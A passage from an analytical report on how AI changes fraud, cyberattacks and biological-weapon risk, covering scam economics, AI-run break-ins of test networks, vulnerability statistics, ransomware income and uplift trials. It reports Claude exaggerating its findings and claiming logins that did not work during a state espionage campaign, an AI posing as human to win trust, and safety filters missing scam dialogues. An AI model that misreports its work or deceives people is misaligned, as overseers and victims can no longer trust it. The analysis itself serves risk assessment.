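For now, Meta's incentives probably matter more than the quality of forged papers. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue, and decided to verify them only where the law required it. Meta disputes that it acts only when forced. It expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam advertising, but earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. In one document, Meta calculated that liability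 for users' losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. Liability on that scale would give it a much stronger reason to limit scammers' access to users.

Anyone judging such rules needs a measure that the platform cannot selectively improve. When Japanese regulators searched Meta's public library of advertisements for scams, Meta's staff ran the same searches and deleted what they found, until the searches returned no results for several days. Stone said that this also removed the advertisements from the platform, so fewer results meant fewer scams. This was true of advertisements that matched those searches, but the searches no longer showed how many others remained.

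### Why scammers screen out sceptics

When scammers contact people, someone has to answer the replies. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) cited the idea that spammers write unpersuasive messages on purpose, which comes from Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). In a catalogue of emails offering a share of a hidden fortune, Herley found that 51 per cent placed the money in Nigeria and another 34 per cent elsewhere in West Africa. Naming Nigeria seems a poor choice, because many people already associated it with scams.

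Herley's explanation is that sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply begins a long exchange that a person has to conduct. Someone who corresponds for two weeks and then grows suspicious has taken up the scammer's time without paying. Most such people delete an absurd email at once. The scammer loses a few people who would have paid, but avoids long exchanges with many more who would not.

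The argument can be put as a model. Call a person viable if the scammer would end up with their money. Let *d* be the share of the population that is viable, *G* the net gain from a viable person and *C* the cost of a conversation with anyone else. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if

*d* > *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*)

If 1 person in 100 is viable, for example, pursuing everyone is profitable only if the gain from a victim is more than 99 times the cost of a failed conversation. Otherwise, the scammer has to choose whom to pursue.

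The scammer cannot see who is viable but can look for signs, such as whether someone answered an absurd email. Suppose these signs add up to a score, and the scammer pursues everyone above some cut-off. A lower cut-off finds more victims and also lets in more people who will waste the scammer's time. Profit is greatest where the next person is only just worth pursuing. At that point, the score must be more common among viable people than among others by a factor of

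((1 − *d*) ÷ *d*) × (*C* ÷ *G*)

This factor rises as viable people become rarer or conversation costs more, and the scammer must then be more selective. The table applies the formula to one of Herley's examples, in which a viable person scores higher than a non-viable one 90 per cent of the time. The dollar amounts are invented.

| Viable people | Cost of a failed conversation | Net gain per victim | Share of viable people pursued | Victims per million people | Failed conversations per million people |
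|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 | $90 | 82% | 82,000 | 164,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $10 | $90 | 34% | 3,400 | 12,800 |
| 1 in 100 | $1 | $99 | 82% | 8,200 | 180,000 |

From the first row to the second, viable people become 10 times rarer but victims become 24 times rarer. The scammer now has to ignore two-thirds of the people who would have paid, because finding them would mean talking to too many people who would not pay.

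The last row shows what happens if a machine makes conversation ten times cheaper. The scammer lowers the cut-off and finds 2.4 times as many victims in the same population. Profit rises by a larger factor, from about $177,000 to $629,000. The additional victims were always vulnerable, but they looked too much like everyone else to be worth pursuing when labour costs were high.

If conversation takes less effort, the opening message should also change. A scammer who wastes little effort on sceptics has less reason to repel them, so the model predicts more plausible approaches. If conversation took no effort, the scammer would pursue everyone, limited only by the number of people contacted and the ability to collect the money.

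AI would also weaken one of the defences Herley suggested, which was to flood scammers with people who look promising but will never pay. Some volunteers already do this by luring scammers into pointless correspondence. When viable people are very rare, such decoys could greatly reduce the number of victims. In one of Herley's calculations, making viable people 10 times rarer cut the number of victims by a factor of 3,500. But decoys work by wasting scammers' labour, so they would do much less damage if AI handled the conversations. Defenders could use AI to produce more decoys, and the outcome would then depend on whose conversations cost less.

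Herley's paper presents a theory and illustrates it, but does not test whether more plausible emails earned scammers less. It also assumes that the machine is as good at conversation as the person it replaces. If victims trusted the machine less, fewer people would fall for the scam, and the scammer could lose more than they saved on wages.

### Machines that win trust

Romance-baiting takes more conversation than most scams. The scammer builds an emotional bond with a victim over weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked people do much of the work under threat of violence. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked inside such operations, most of them trafficking survivors, and with 5 scam victims.

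In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff found targets and gained their trust. The other 13 per cent managed the operation and collected and laundered the victims' money. The workers screened their targets much as Herley's model predicts. They dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept expressing doubts, so that they could spend their time on more promising targets.

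All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said that ChatGPT was part of daily operations. Workers mainly used it to translate, polish their writing and draft replies. Fewer than 35 per cent of the insiders described attempts to automate the work, such as having one worker run many chats at once, and none reported a scam that ran entirely without people. They said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than API access to a model.

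So the last row of the table did not yet describe the compounds. They forced people to talk to victims, which kept costs low, so automating the conversations would have saved them little money. A small gang without captive workers has more to gain, because AI could do the work of a workforce it could never have recruited. Gressel and colleagues expect the compounds to automate too, as models become cheaper and police raids make large workforces riskier to house.

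They also tested whether a model could do the job. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a person and the other was an AI system, built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that pretended to be human. Both followed the same general plan for building trust, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

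Forty-six per cent of participants complied with the AI's request and 18 per cent with the human's. Participants also gave the AI higher trust scores (*p* = 0.007) and sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages. Several described it as a good listener. Some briefly doubted that it was human, usually because it seemed to know so much.

The result shows that a model can keep up a convincing friendship for a week, which is most of what the compounds' workers do. It is poor evidence of how much better the model would be than a scammer. With 22 participants, the gap in compliance amounts to about six people. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and some participants may have preferred the tool. The human partners worked at a university and had six hours of training, whereas compound workers have months of practice and face punishment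 if they fail. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better.

Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings. And the volunteers had agreed to talk to both partners every day, so the experiment, like most of those on political persuasion, did not test how hard it is to reach people. It also did not test collecting the money. Safety filters are unlikely to interrupt such a conversation, however. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three widely used filters, and none flagged any of them, probably because friendly messages look harmless one at a time.

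OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a real operation that automated part of the conversation with victims. Date Bait, which very likely ran from Cambodia, offered Indonesian men a fake dating service. It found them through social media advertisements aimed at people interested in luxury goods. Those who clicked chatted first with an AI chatbot, which passed them to human workers who used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. The workers then pressed the men for a series of larger and larger payments.

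The operation had departments for lead generation, reception and supervision, and it used ChatGPT to write daily reports that estimated how much each target might still pay. Judging by its own records, it seems to have dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and taken in thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this. The chatbot handled the stage at which most targets drop out, which is where the cheapest labour would go under Herley's model, and human scammers took over when there was money to be made.

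A second operation, False Witness, posed as law firms that could recover money that people had lost to scams. Herley had suggested that past victims would be unusually promising targets for this kind of fraud. The operators could more easily find people who would fall for it in such a group, so they had less need to reduce the effort each conversation took. They used ChatGPT mostly for translation, and also to produce fake credentials. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public warnings.

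OpenAI saw only fragments of each scam it disrupted, so it could not compare them reliably. It still judged that how a scam reached people contributed significantly to its success, regardless of how much the scam used AI. This fits Date Bait, whose chatbot could talk only to men who had clicked on an advertisement. But translation makes skill and reach harder to separate. A worker who speaks only Chinese cannot defraud an Indonesian without translation, so a model that translates well also increases the number of people the worker can approach.

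### Collecting the money

In Florêncio and Herley's account of bank fraud, a shortage of money mules left thieves with more stolen passwords than they could use. Researchers found a similar shortage in the spam trade. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced three months of spam for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software from the email to the sale, and made more than 100 purchases to see who handled the payments. According to Dark Reading's *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales*, a handful of banks processed the payments for 95 per cent of the products advertised, and three of them served most of the trade.

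A spammer can replace a blocked website or sending computer, but few banks will take card payments for a seller of counterfeit drugs, so the banks were a promising place to intervene. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that Visa and Mastercard forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. When someone complains about a sale, the card company warns the merchant's bank, which must either contest the complaint or prevent further sales. A bank that does neither faces rising fines.

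Brand owners and researchers began to use this procedure systematically, buying goods from suspect sites, identifying the bank behind each payment and complaining to the card companies. Slashdot's *Visa and MasterCard Take Fight To Scammers* reports that 12 banks handled most of their purchases and that the merchant accounts usually closed within a month of a complaint. In November 2011, when Microsoft started complaining about sellers of pirated software, one sales programme told its advertisers that its accounts were frozen and it had to stop taking software orders. Two months later, a leading seller wrote that the business was coming to an end.

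That is strong evidence that payment was the binding constraint for these sellers. Losing a bank was enough to stop them, even though they still had their spam, websites and customers. More persuasive emails would not have helped while they could not take payments.

The sellers did adapt. McCoy (2016), a researcher who worked on these interventions, described how payment processors that served counterfeiters tried to detect and refuse the investigators' test purchases while letting real customers through. The processors also shared blacklists of suspected investigators with one another. Like Herley's scammers, they had to sort people with imperfect information. They risked losing the account if they refused too few buyers and lost sales if they refused too many. The intervention therefore imposed a cost even when it did not close an account.

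The same constraint may not hold for today's largest scams. A customer who wants cheap pills expects to pay by card, and the card company can punish the bank. Romance-baiting victims believe they are investing and send cryptocurrency, so there may be no such company to complain to. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. At that volume, the difficulty of moving money can hardly limit these scams as much as it limited the bank thieves who depended on a few mules.

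The authorities can still recover some of the stolen money. In March 2025 American prosecutors said that the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a stock scam, who found victims through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. In the case of the Canadian air force recruiter, a police investigator helped trace C$65,000 to Nigeria but said that the accounts there were out of reach. These cases show that seizure is possible, but not what share of stolen money is recovered or how much launderers charge for the risk. A rise in that charge would suggest that ways to collect the money were becoming scarce.

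Collecting the money also takes skilled people. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed consistently said that low-level workers gained a victim's trust and then handed the victim to a senior specialist. The specialist's work is brief but requires improvisation, and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing this job even if AI takes over the rest.

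If so, the number of specialists limits how much automation can add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compound has 10 specialists who can each deal with 20 victims a month, and that its other workers bring them 150 victims a month. An AI system that brought them 600 would raise the number defrauded only from 150 to 200. The compound could then train more specialists, perhaps from the workers AI had replaced. How soon this eased the limit would depend on how rare the talent is. Syndicates seem to think it is rare, since they guard the task so closely.

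### What the losses can show about AI

Fraud causes large losses, and much of it involves social media. Meta's documents cite an estimate that scam compounds in Southeast Asia cost consumers $63 billion a year. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2025 that one in three successful American scams involved a Meta platform. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54 per cent of payment-related scam losses in 2023.

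These figures measure where victims met scammers or how much they lost, not the effect of AI. Victims often cannot know whether a person or an AI wrote the messages. Reuters attributes the recent surge in fraud to untraceable cryptocurrency payments, organised crime and AI tools for making advertisements. All three grew during the same years, so readers cannot tell from the total how much each contributed.

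Part of the growth came too early for chatbots to have caused it. Meta's documents describe a surge in online fraud in 2022, but ChatGPT was released only at the end of that November. That year, Meta also found a network of more than 100,000 accounts that posed as American soldiers and sent millions of messages a week. In the compounds, language models became the central writing tool only in 2024, when the syndicates already had buildings, workers and methods.

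The relevant measure of AI's effect on fraud is uplift, meaning how much more scammers steal with AI than they would with the translation software and ready-made scripts they had before. Counting the scams that involve AI doesn't measure this. If every worker in a scam compound uses ChatGPT, AI is involved in everything the compound steals, including money the same workers would have stolen without it.

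Comparing losses across languages is one way to estimate how much AI has added to the syndicates' takings. Workers in scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that ChatGPT lets them write fluently in languages including Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. If AI has added much, losses since 2024 should have risen fastest among speakers of languages that few workers knew, and more slowly among Chinese speakers, whom the syndicates could already deceive without it. The comparison would have to allow for differences in wealth, policing and the price of advertising. If losses had risen equally in both groups, translation would probably not be the main cause, and cheaper contact with victims or easier collection of money would be a better explanation.

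## Cyberattacks: finding flaws, breaking in and profiting

Attackers can break into a computer network without fooling anyone, because some software mistakes let an outsider read files or take control of a machine. In a typical attack, someone finds such a flaw and works out how to exploit it. An intruder then uses the exploit against a particular organisation and moves through its network towards something valuable. Finally, the intruder has to gain from the break-in. A criminal may demand a ransom or sell stolen data, while a spy passes documents to a government.

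Many intruders skip the first two stages by using a flaw that is already public or a password that someone left exposed. In the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). A very skilled model therefore adds most against targets that have already fixed known flaws and secured their passwords.

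### Breaking into test networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking skill with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

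Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI expected it to stay unsolved for much longer than it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and that the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

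Twelve successes in a row don't guarantee a thirteenth, since a model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of achieving them. Even a 78 per cent success rate would be remarkable against a network that experts had tried to secure.

The move from no successes to only successes probably exaggerates the growth in skill, because solving a range means completing a long chain of steps, and a moderate improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has 10 steps and one failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time completes 3 per cent of its attacks, while a model with a 95 per cent success rate at each step completes 60 per cent.

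Tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' security risks, show a large but less abrupt gain. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on one set of multi-stage attacks rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. In another set, which uses real software and hardware, success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

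AISI's results came from models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. A setup mistake also gave the models access to some internal systems, so they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would, though without any login details. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the next version of the range will test breaking into the network separately from moving around inside it.

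*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other differences between the test network and a working company's. The test network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Its size could have made the test harder or easier, since a small network has fewer ways in but is quicker to search.

The most important omission was a security team to watch for intruders and respond to them. The range had only automated protection. If each step of the invented 10-step attack carried a 10 per cent chance that a defender would notice and shut the intruder out, even a model that never made a technical mistake would finish only 35 per cent of the time. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* therefore calls for evaluations with active defenders. However, many real organisations have no one watching at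 night, and the test may be more realistic for them.

AISI also regards its results as a minimum, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve a model's performance. The test shows high capability, but AISI didn't measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

### What Mythos could do

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them, two skills that arguments about hacking models often treat as one. It combines the results of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Anthropic's own tests were consistent with this, since Mythos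 Preview often wrote a serious kind of exploit that earlier models rarely managed.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. The number of serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million of free model use, so the organisations had a better model and were also searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

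The case of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, supports that suspicion. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere, its clearest advantage over earlier models was that it raised fewer false alarms, which means less work for the people who check each report.

Mythos Preview may also have required less skill to use. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who said it could find more flaws than earlier models from a weaker prompt. For misuse, that may matter more than a record score, because expert hackers could already do much of what the model does, while a model that novices can direct without expertise adds new attackers.

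### Counting flaws and attacks

If skill were the main limit on cyberattacks, a jump this large should show up outside the laboratory. The number of known flaws has risen sharply. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws for 2026 by 13 November. A separate tally gave 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of flaws and says this share has stayed steady.

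If the share held steady in both years, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 670 to 1,400. Had attackers been able to handle only 670 a year, the share would have fallen to about 0.7 per cent. The steady share therefore doesn't show that greater skill has made little difference to attackers.

Two explanations are consistent with attackers exploiting a constant share of published flaws. Attackers may already have had the skill to exploit more flaws than were available, so defenders gave them more opportunities by publishing more. Or attackers' ability to exploit flaws may have grown about as fast as the number published. The percentage alone can't show which explanation is right, and only the second implies that attackers' skill was a limit and that AI has eased it.

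Google's threat researchers also found growth, counting 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, in *Google*), a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. They attributed the rise to attackers' quick use of flaws that were already public, not to a surge in newly discovered ones. This is some evidence that attackers are becoming more skilled at exploitation, since turning a public flaw into a working attack takes expertise or a good model.

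Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, counts published and exploited flaws separately and advises against dividing one count by the other. More organisations can now assign official ID numbers to flaws, which increases the published total even if software is no worse. That change does not affect lists of exploited flaws, but these record when a flaw was listed, which may be long after the first attack. The scoreboard combines several such lists and shows 674 additions in eight months, almost five times Google's count for the same period.

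| Who counted | What they counted | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, in Cornelißen | Published flaws | Not given | 100,222 by 13 November |
| Separate tally, in Cornelißen | Published flaws | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November |
| Google, in Greig | Flaws that attackers exploited | 127 | 141 by the end of August |
| Zero Day Clock | Additions to lists of exploited flaws | Not given | 674 in eight months |

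Official lists of exploited flaws can miss attacks entirely. VulnCheck runs decoy systems that record what intruders do. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five flaws in medical-records software within a day of the flaws receiving official numbers. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, yet the US government's list included none of the flaws involved. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, so a high attack count doesn't necessarily mean there were many attackers.

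Attackers have also had less time to exploit a flaw published in November than one published in January. When the number of published flaws grows quickly, recent flaws make up more of the total, so the share exploited looks lower than it will eventually be. The count of exploited flaws doesn't measure damage either, because a flaw that a spy uses against one ministry counts the same as one that criminals use against thousands of companies.

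Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in published flaws to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 of the year's flaws by 9 November, or about 0.5 per cent, but many other researchers and companies were searching too. They usually report what they find, while criminals and spies have good reason to keep the flaws they find secret. The published total therefore mainly measures how hard and how well defenders search.

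In July, VulnCheck estimated that attackers had exploited about 1 per cent of the flaws that AI had discovered. One of its researchers concluded that AI was so far helping vulnerability research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). That conclusion was reasonable in July, although defenders had found many of those flaws only recently.

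The number of working attacks also seems to have grown more slowly than the number of known flaws. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and technical write-ups by mid-August, 87 per cent of their total for 2025. Their monthly rate was roughly 40 per cent higher than in 2025. Some of that increase reflects how much the staff could read, and much of what AI added to code-sharing sites was worthless. The staff most often rejected entries because they contained no exploit.

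### AI in real break-ins

Criminals were slow to adopt language models. In 2023 the security company Sophos found only about 100 posts about AI on two criminal forums, compared with about 1,000 about cryptocurrency over the same period. Many of the users it studied doubted the models were useful or suspected that criminal versions were scams. Forum posts are an imperfect guide, because a hacker with a profitable method may not advertise it. Still, they suggest early models gave ordinary criminals little they wanted.

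In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had gone much further, using its Claude models in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The hackers succeeded in only a small number of cases.

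Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings and claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, so people still had to check the results. People had also chosen the targets, which for an espionage agency depend on what its government wants to know. The case shows that AI can replace much of the labour in an intrusion, but not how many of the break-ins the hackers would have managed without it.

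More recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that less skilled attackers are following. Among the people it observed using AI for cyber operations, the share it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of its study to 56 per cent in the second. The growth was concentrated in what attackers do after breaking in. Anthropic says only the most sophisticated attackers could once work through every stage of an attack. But part of the rise may come from better detection, as with OpenAI's takedown reports.

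The clearest change in Britain came in autumn 2026. On 3 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents could come within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Martin also reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

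The two statements are compatible because more AI-assisted attacks need not mean more attacks in total, as with fraud. However, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said that AI agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people working without them, and cost little to run. Criminals and state-backed groups were both using them, often with cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers, although open-weight models still trail the best public ones.

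None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC said that basic security practices would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This suggests that the extra attacks, if there were any, came from AI making it easier to find organisations that had neglected known problems, not from the skills that AISI had tested in Zero Energy. A company with one forgotten password might once have stayed safe for years because no attacker had time to look for it, but an agent can search day and night.

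These attacks were also easy to detect because the software generates a lot of conspicuous network activity. This gives watchful defenders an advantage for now, but the NCSC cautioned that future software might be designed more for stealth.

### Whether break-ins pay

Ransomware is the best place to look for the payoff step in cybercrime. A gang locks or copies an organisation's files and demands money to restore them or keep them private. The gang's income is roughly

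income = break-ins × share of victims who pay × average payment

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects reports of suspicious payments from financial institutions, counted 1,512 ransomware incidents in 2023 and 1,476 in 2024, a fall of only 2 per cent. Total payments fell from about $1.1 billion to about $734 million, and the average per incident fell by about a third, from about $730,000 to $500,000. Police disrupted two of the largest gangs around the start of 2024, which probably explains part of the drop.

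Victims have also become less willing to pay. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims, says that 85 per cent of its clients paid in early 2019 but only 23 per cent did in the third quarter of 2025. Its clients aren't a random sample, but at those rates a gang would need 3.7 times as many break-ins to get the same number of paying victims.

Both sets of figures predate the strongest hacking models, so they can't show how those models have affected criminal income. They do show that income can fall sharply while the number of attacks hardly changes. Better backups, police action and refusal to pay can all reduce what attackers earn, and none requires defenders to match an attacker's technical skill.

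But although a lower payment rate reduces the average income from each break-in, a gang can still earn more by using cheaper break-ins to attack more victims. Stealing more passwords brought no such benefit when money mules were scarce. The Treasury put the median payment in 2024 at about $155,000. If 23 per cent of victims paid that much, an average break-in would bring in about $36,000 before wages and laundering costs. At AISI's median cost of $168 an attempt, a gang could make more than 200 attempts before its computing bill reached that sum.

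AISI's cost figure comes from a laboratory test with no defenders, so the comparison is only an illustration. Still, it suggests that the price of running a model is unlikely to hold a gang back. A shortage of people to negotiate with victims and launder the money could, if gangs had already breached more networks than they could use for extortion.

Underground market prices could help show whether breaking in or collecting the money limits the harm, because some criminals break into networks only to sell the access to others. If AI made break-ins more plentiful, the price of access to similar companies should fall. If the price fell but ransomware income didn't rise, the limit would be collecting the money. If the price stayed high, that would suggest breaking in was still the hard part.

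### The repair backlog

Defenders also have a distribution problem. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and it reaches the affected computers. AI has made finding flaws much easier than writing fixes or distributing them.

In November 2026 VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI had found. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent had a confirmed fix. The true share may be higher, since maintainers don't always announce repairs promptly and some reports may have been recent, duplicated or wrong. Even if the ledger had missed nine out of every ten repairs, more than half of the flaws would still have been unfixed.

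Maintainers have to confirm that a flaw is real, then change the program without breaking something else. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers. If a project receives 500 valid reports a month and can repair 100 flaws, its backlog grows by 400 a month. If a model raises the number of reports to 1,000 and the project can still repair only 100, the backlog grows by 900 a month. A model that raises fewer false alarms leaves volunteers more time for real flaws, and one that also writes reliable fixes would help more.

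Well-funded projects can fix flaws much faster. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a month. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. The number of reports therefore hasn't overwhelmed everyone, and the gap between rich and poor projects may matter more than the average.

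Even a finished fix doesn't protect users until they install it. A hospital may delay an update because it could interrupt access to patient records, and a factory may have to stop production to install one. Publishing a fix also reveals that a flaw existed, which gives attackers a reason to exploit it quickly, and in VulnCheck's decoy network they did so in less than a day.

Defenders who protect 95 per cent of computers may still lose. If 100,000 organisations use a program and 95 per cent install the fix for a flaw, 5,000 remain exposed, and an AI agent can search for them with little effort. Finding flaws faster helps defenders most if they repair them before attackers know where to look, because once a flaw is public, the advantage goes to whoever acts first.

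Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If a company's defensive agent crashes its own machines, it causes the damage it was meant to prevent, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes a machine has only lost one target. Chismon therefore expects AI to help attackers more in the short term. How long that lasts depends on how far organisations come to trust automatic repairs, as well as on how good the models are.

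### Spies, criminals and saboteurs

A state espionage agency already has expert hackers and doesn't need its victims to pay. The skill AISI measured should matter most against its hardest targets, which are organisations that have closed the easy ways in. If a model can break into a hardened network for a few hundred dollars, an agency could try many more such networks with the same staff. The low success rate in the 2025 campaign suggests that skill was still a limit then, and models have improved greatly since. As break-ins become easier, the agency may instead be limited by how well it can choose useful targets, stay hidden and make sense of what it steals.

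Ordinary criminals can choose their victims, so they have less need for exceptional skill. The attacks the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 exploited old weaknesses, which were evidently plentiful. For these attackers, AI probably helps mainly by making searching and breaking in less work, while their income depends on how many victims pay. Neither break-ins nor income has a proven limit. More skill would expose more companies to attack, but stopping payments or repairing common flaws could reduce the harm more than keeping the best model away from criminals.

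Attacks on infrastructure such as power and water systems are too rare for annual counts to show much. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. AISI has tested AI models for some of the skills required, using a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model tested by then had failed all 10. A simulation can't show whether an intruder could get past a real plant's operators and safety equipment, or keep the power off once engineers started to restore it.

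Motive also limits such attacks. A criminal who wants a ransom may prefer a victim whose government won't retaliate, and a state may keep its access to a power grid in reserve for a war. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change attackers' basic goals. If that is right, better models would mainly raise the risk from people who already want to cause physical damage but lack the skill. There may be very few of them, but one successful attack could do more harm than thousands of ransomware attacks, so a year without an incident is weak evidence that the danger is small.

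## Biological weapons: what AI help changes and what still stands in the way

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to judge AI's effect by counting them, so researchers run uplift trials. They give some people an AI model and others only the tools they would have had anyway, usually the internet, and compare how well the two groups do at a task related to making a weapon.

A trial's design determines what it can show. Researchers can recruit novices to test whether AI might make an amateur dangerous, or trained biologists to test whether it makes skilled people more dangerous. The trial measures everything AI adds to ordinary research if the comparison group has the internet, but only the newer model's improvement if that group has an older model. Participants are not allowed to attempt the harmful task itself, so they write a plan, answer questions or do laboratory work with harmless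 materials. Success may mean a high mark from a grader or a physical sample that passes a test.

### Trials of written work

RAND published one of the first such trials in 2024. Fifteen teams planned a biological attack as an exercise, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) notes that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large almost two times in three.

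OpenAI's 2024 trial tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On a 10-point scale, the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither effect was statistically significant. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's.

Anthropic found a larger gain in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues report an uplift of 2.53 times the control group's result. With such small groups, one or two unusually able participants could have changed that figure a lot.

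Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial for Amazon, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the biological part, 49 people with a little relevant education planned an attack with a model Amazon had not yet released, and 45 planned one with only the internet. Another 45 planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

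The researchers found no material uplift in biology, although they did find it for radiological weapons. Their strict definition of material uplift required AI to improve a score by at least a tenth of the scale, with statistical significance, for both new plans and revised ones. A model that helped people start a plan but not improve one would not have met it. The biological result therefore doesn't rule out smaller or partial uplift, but it is still the best evidence that a capable model does not automatically produce better attack plans.

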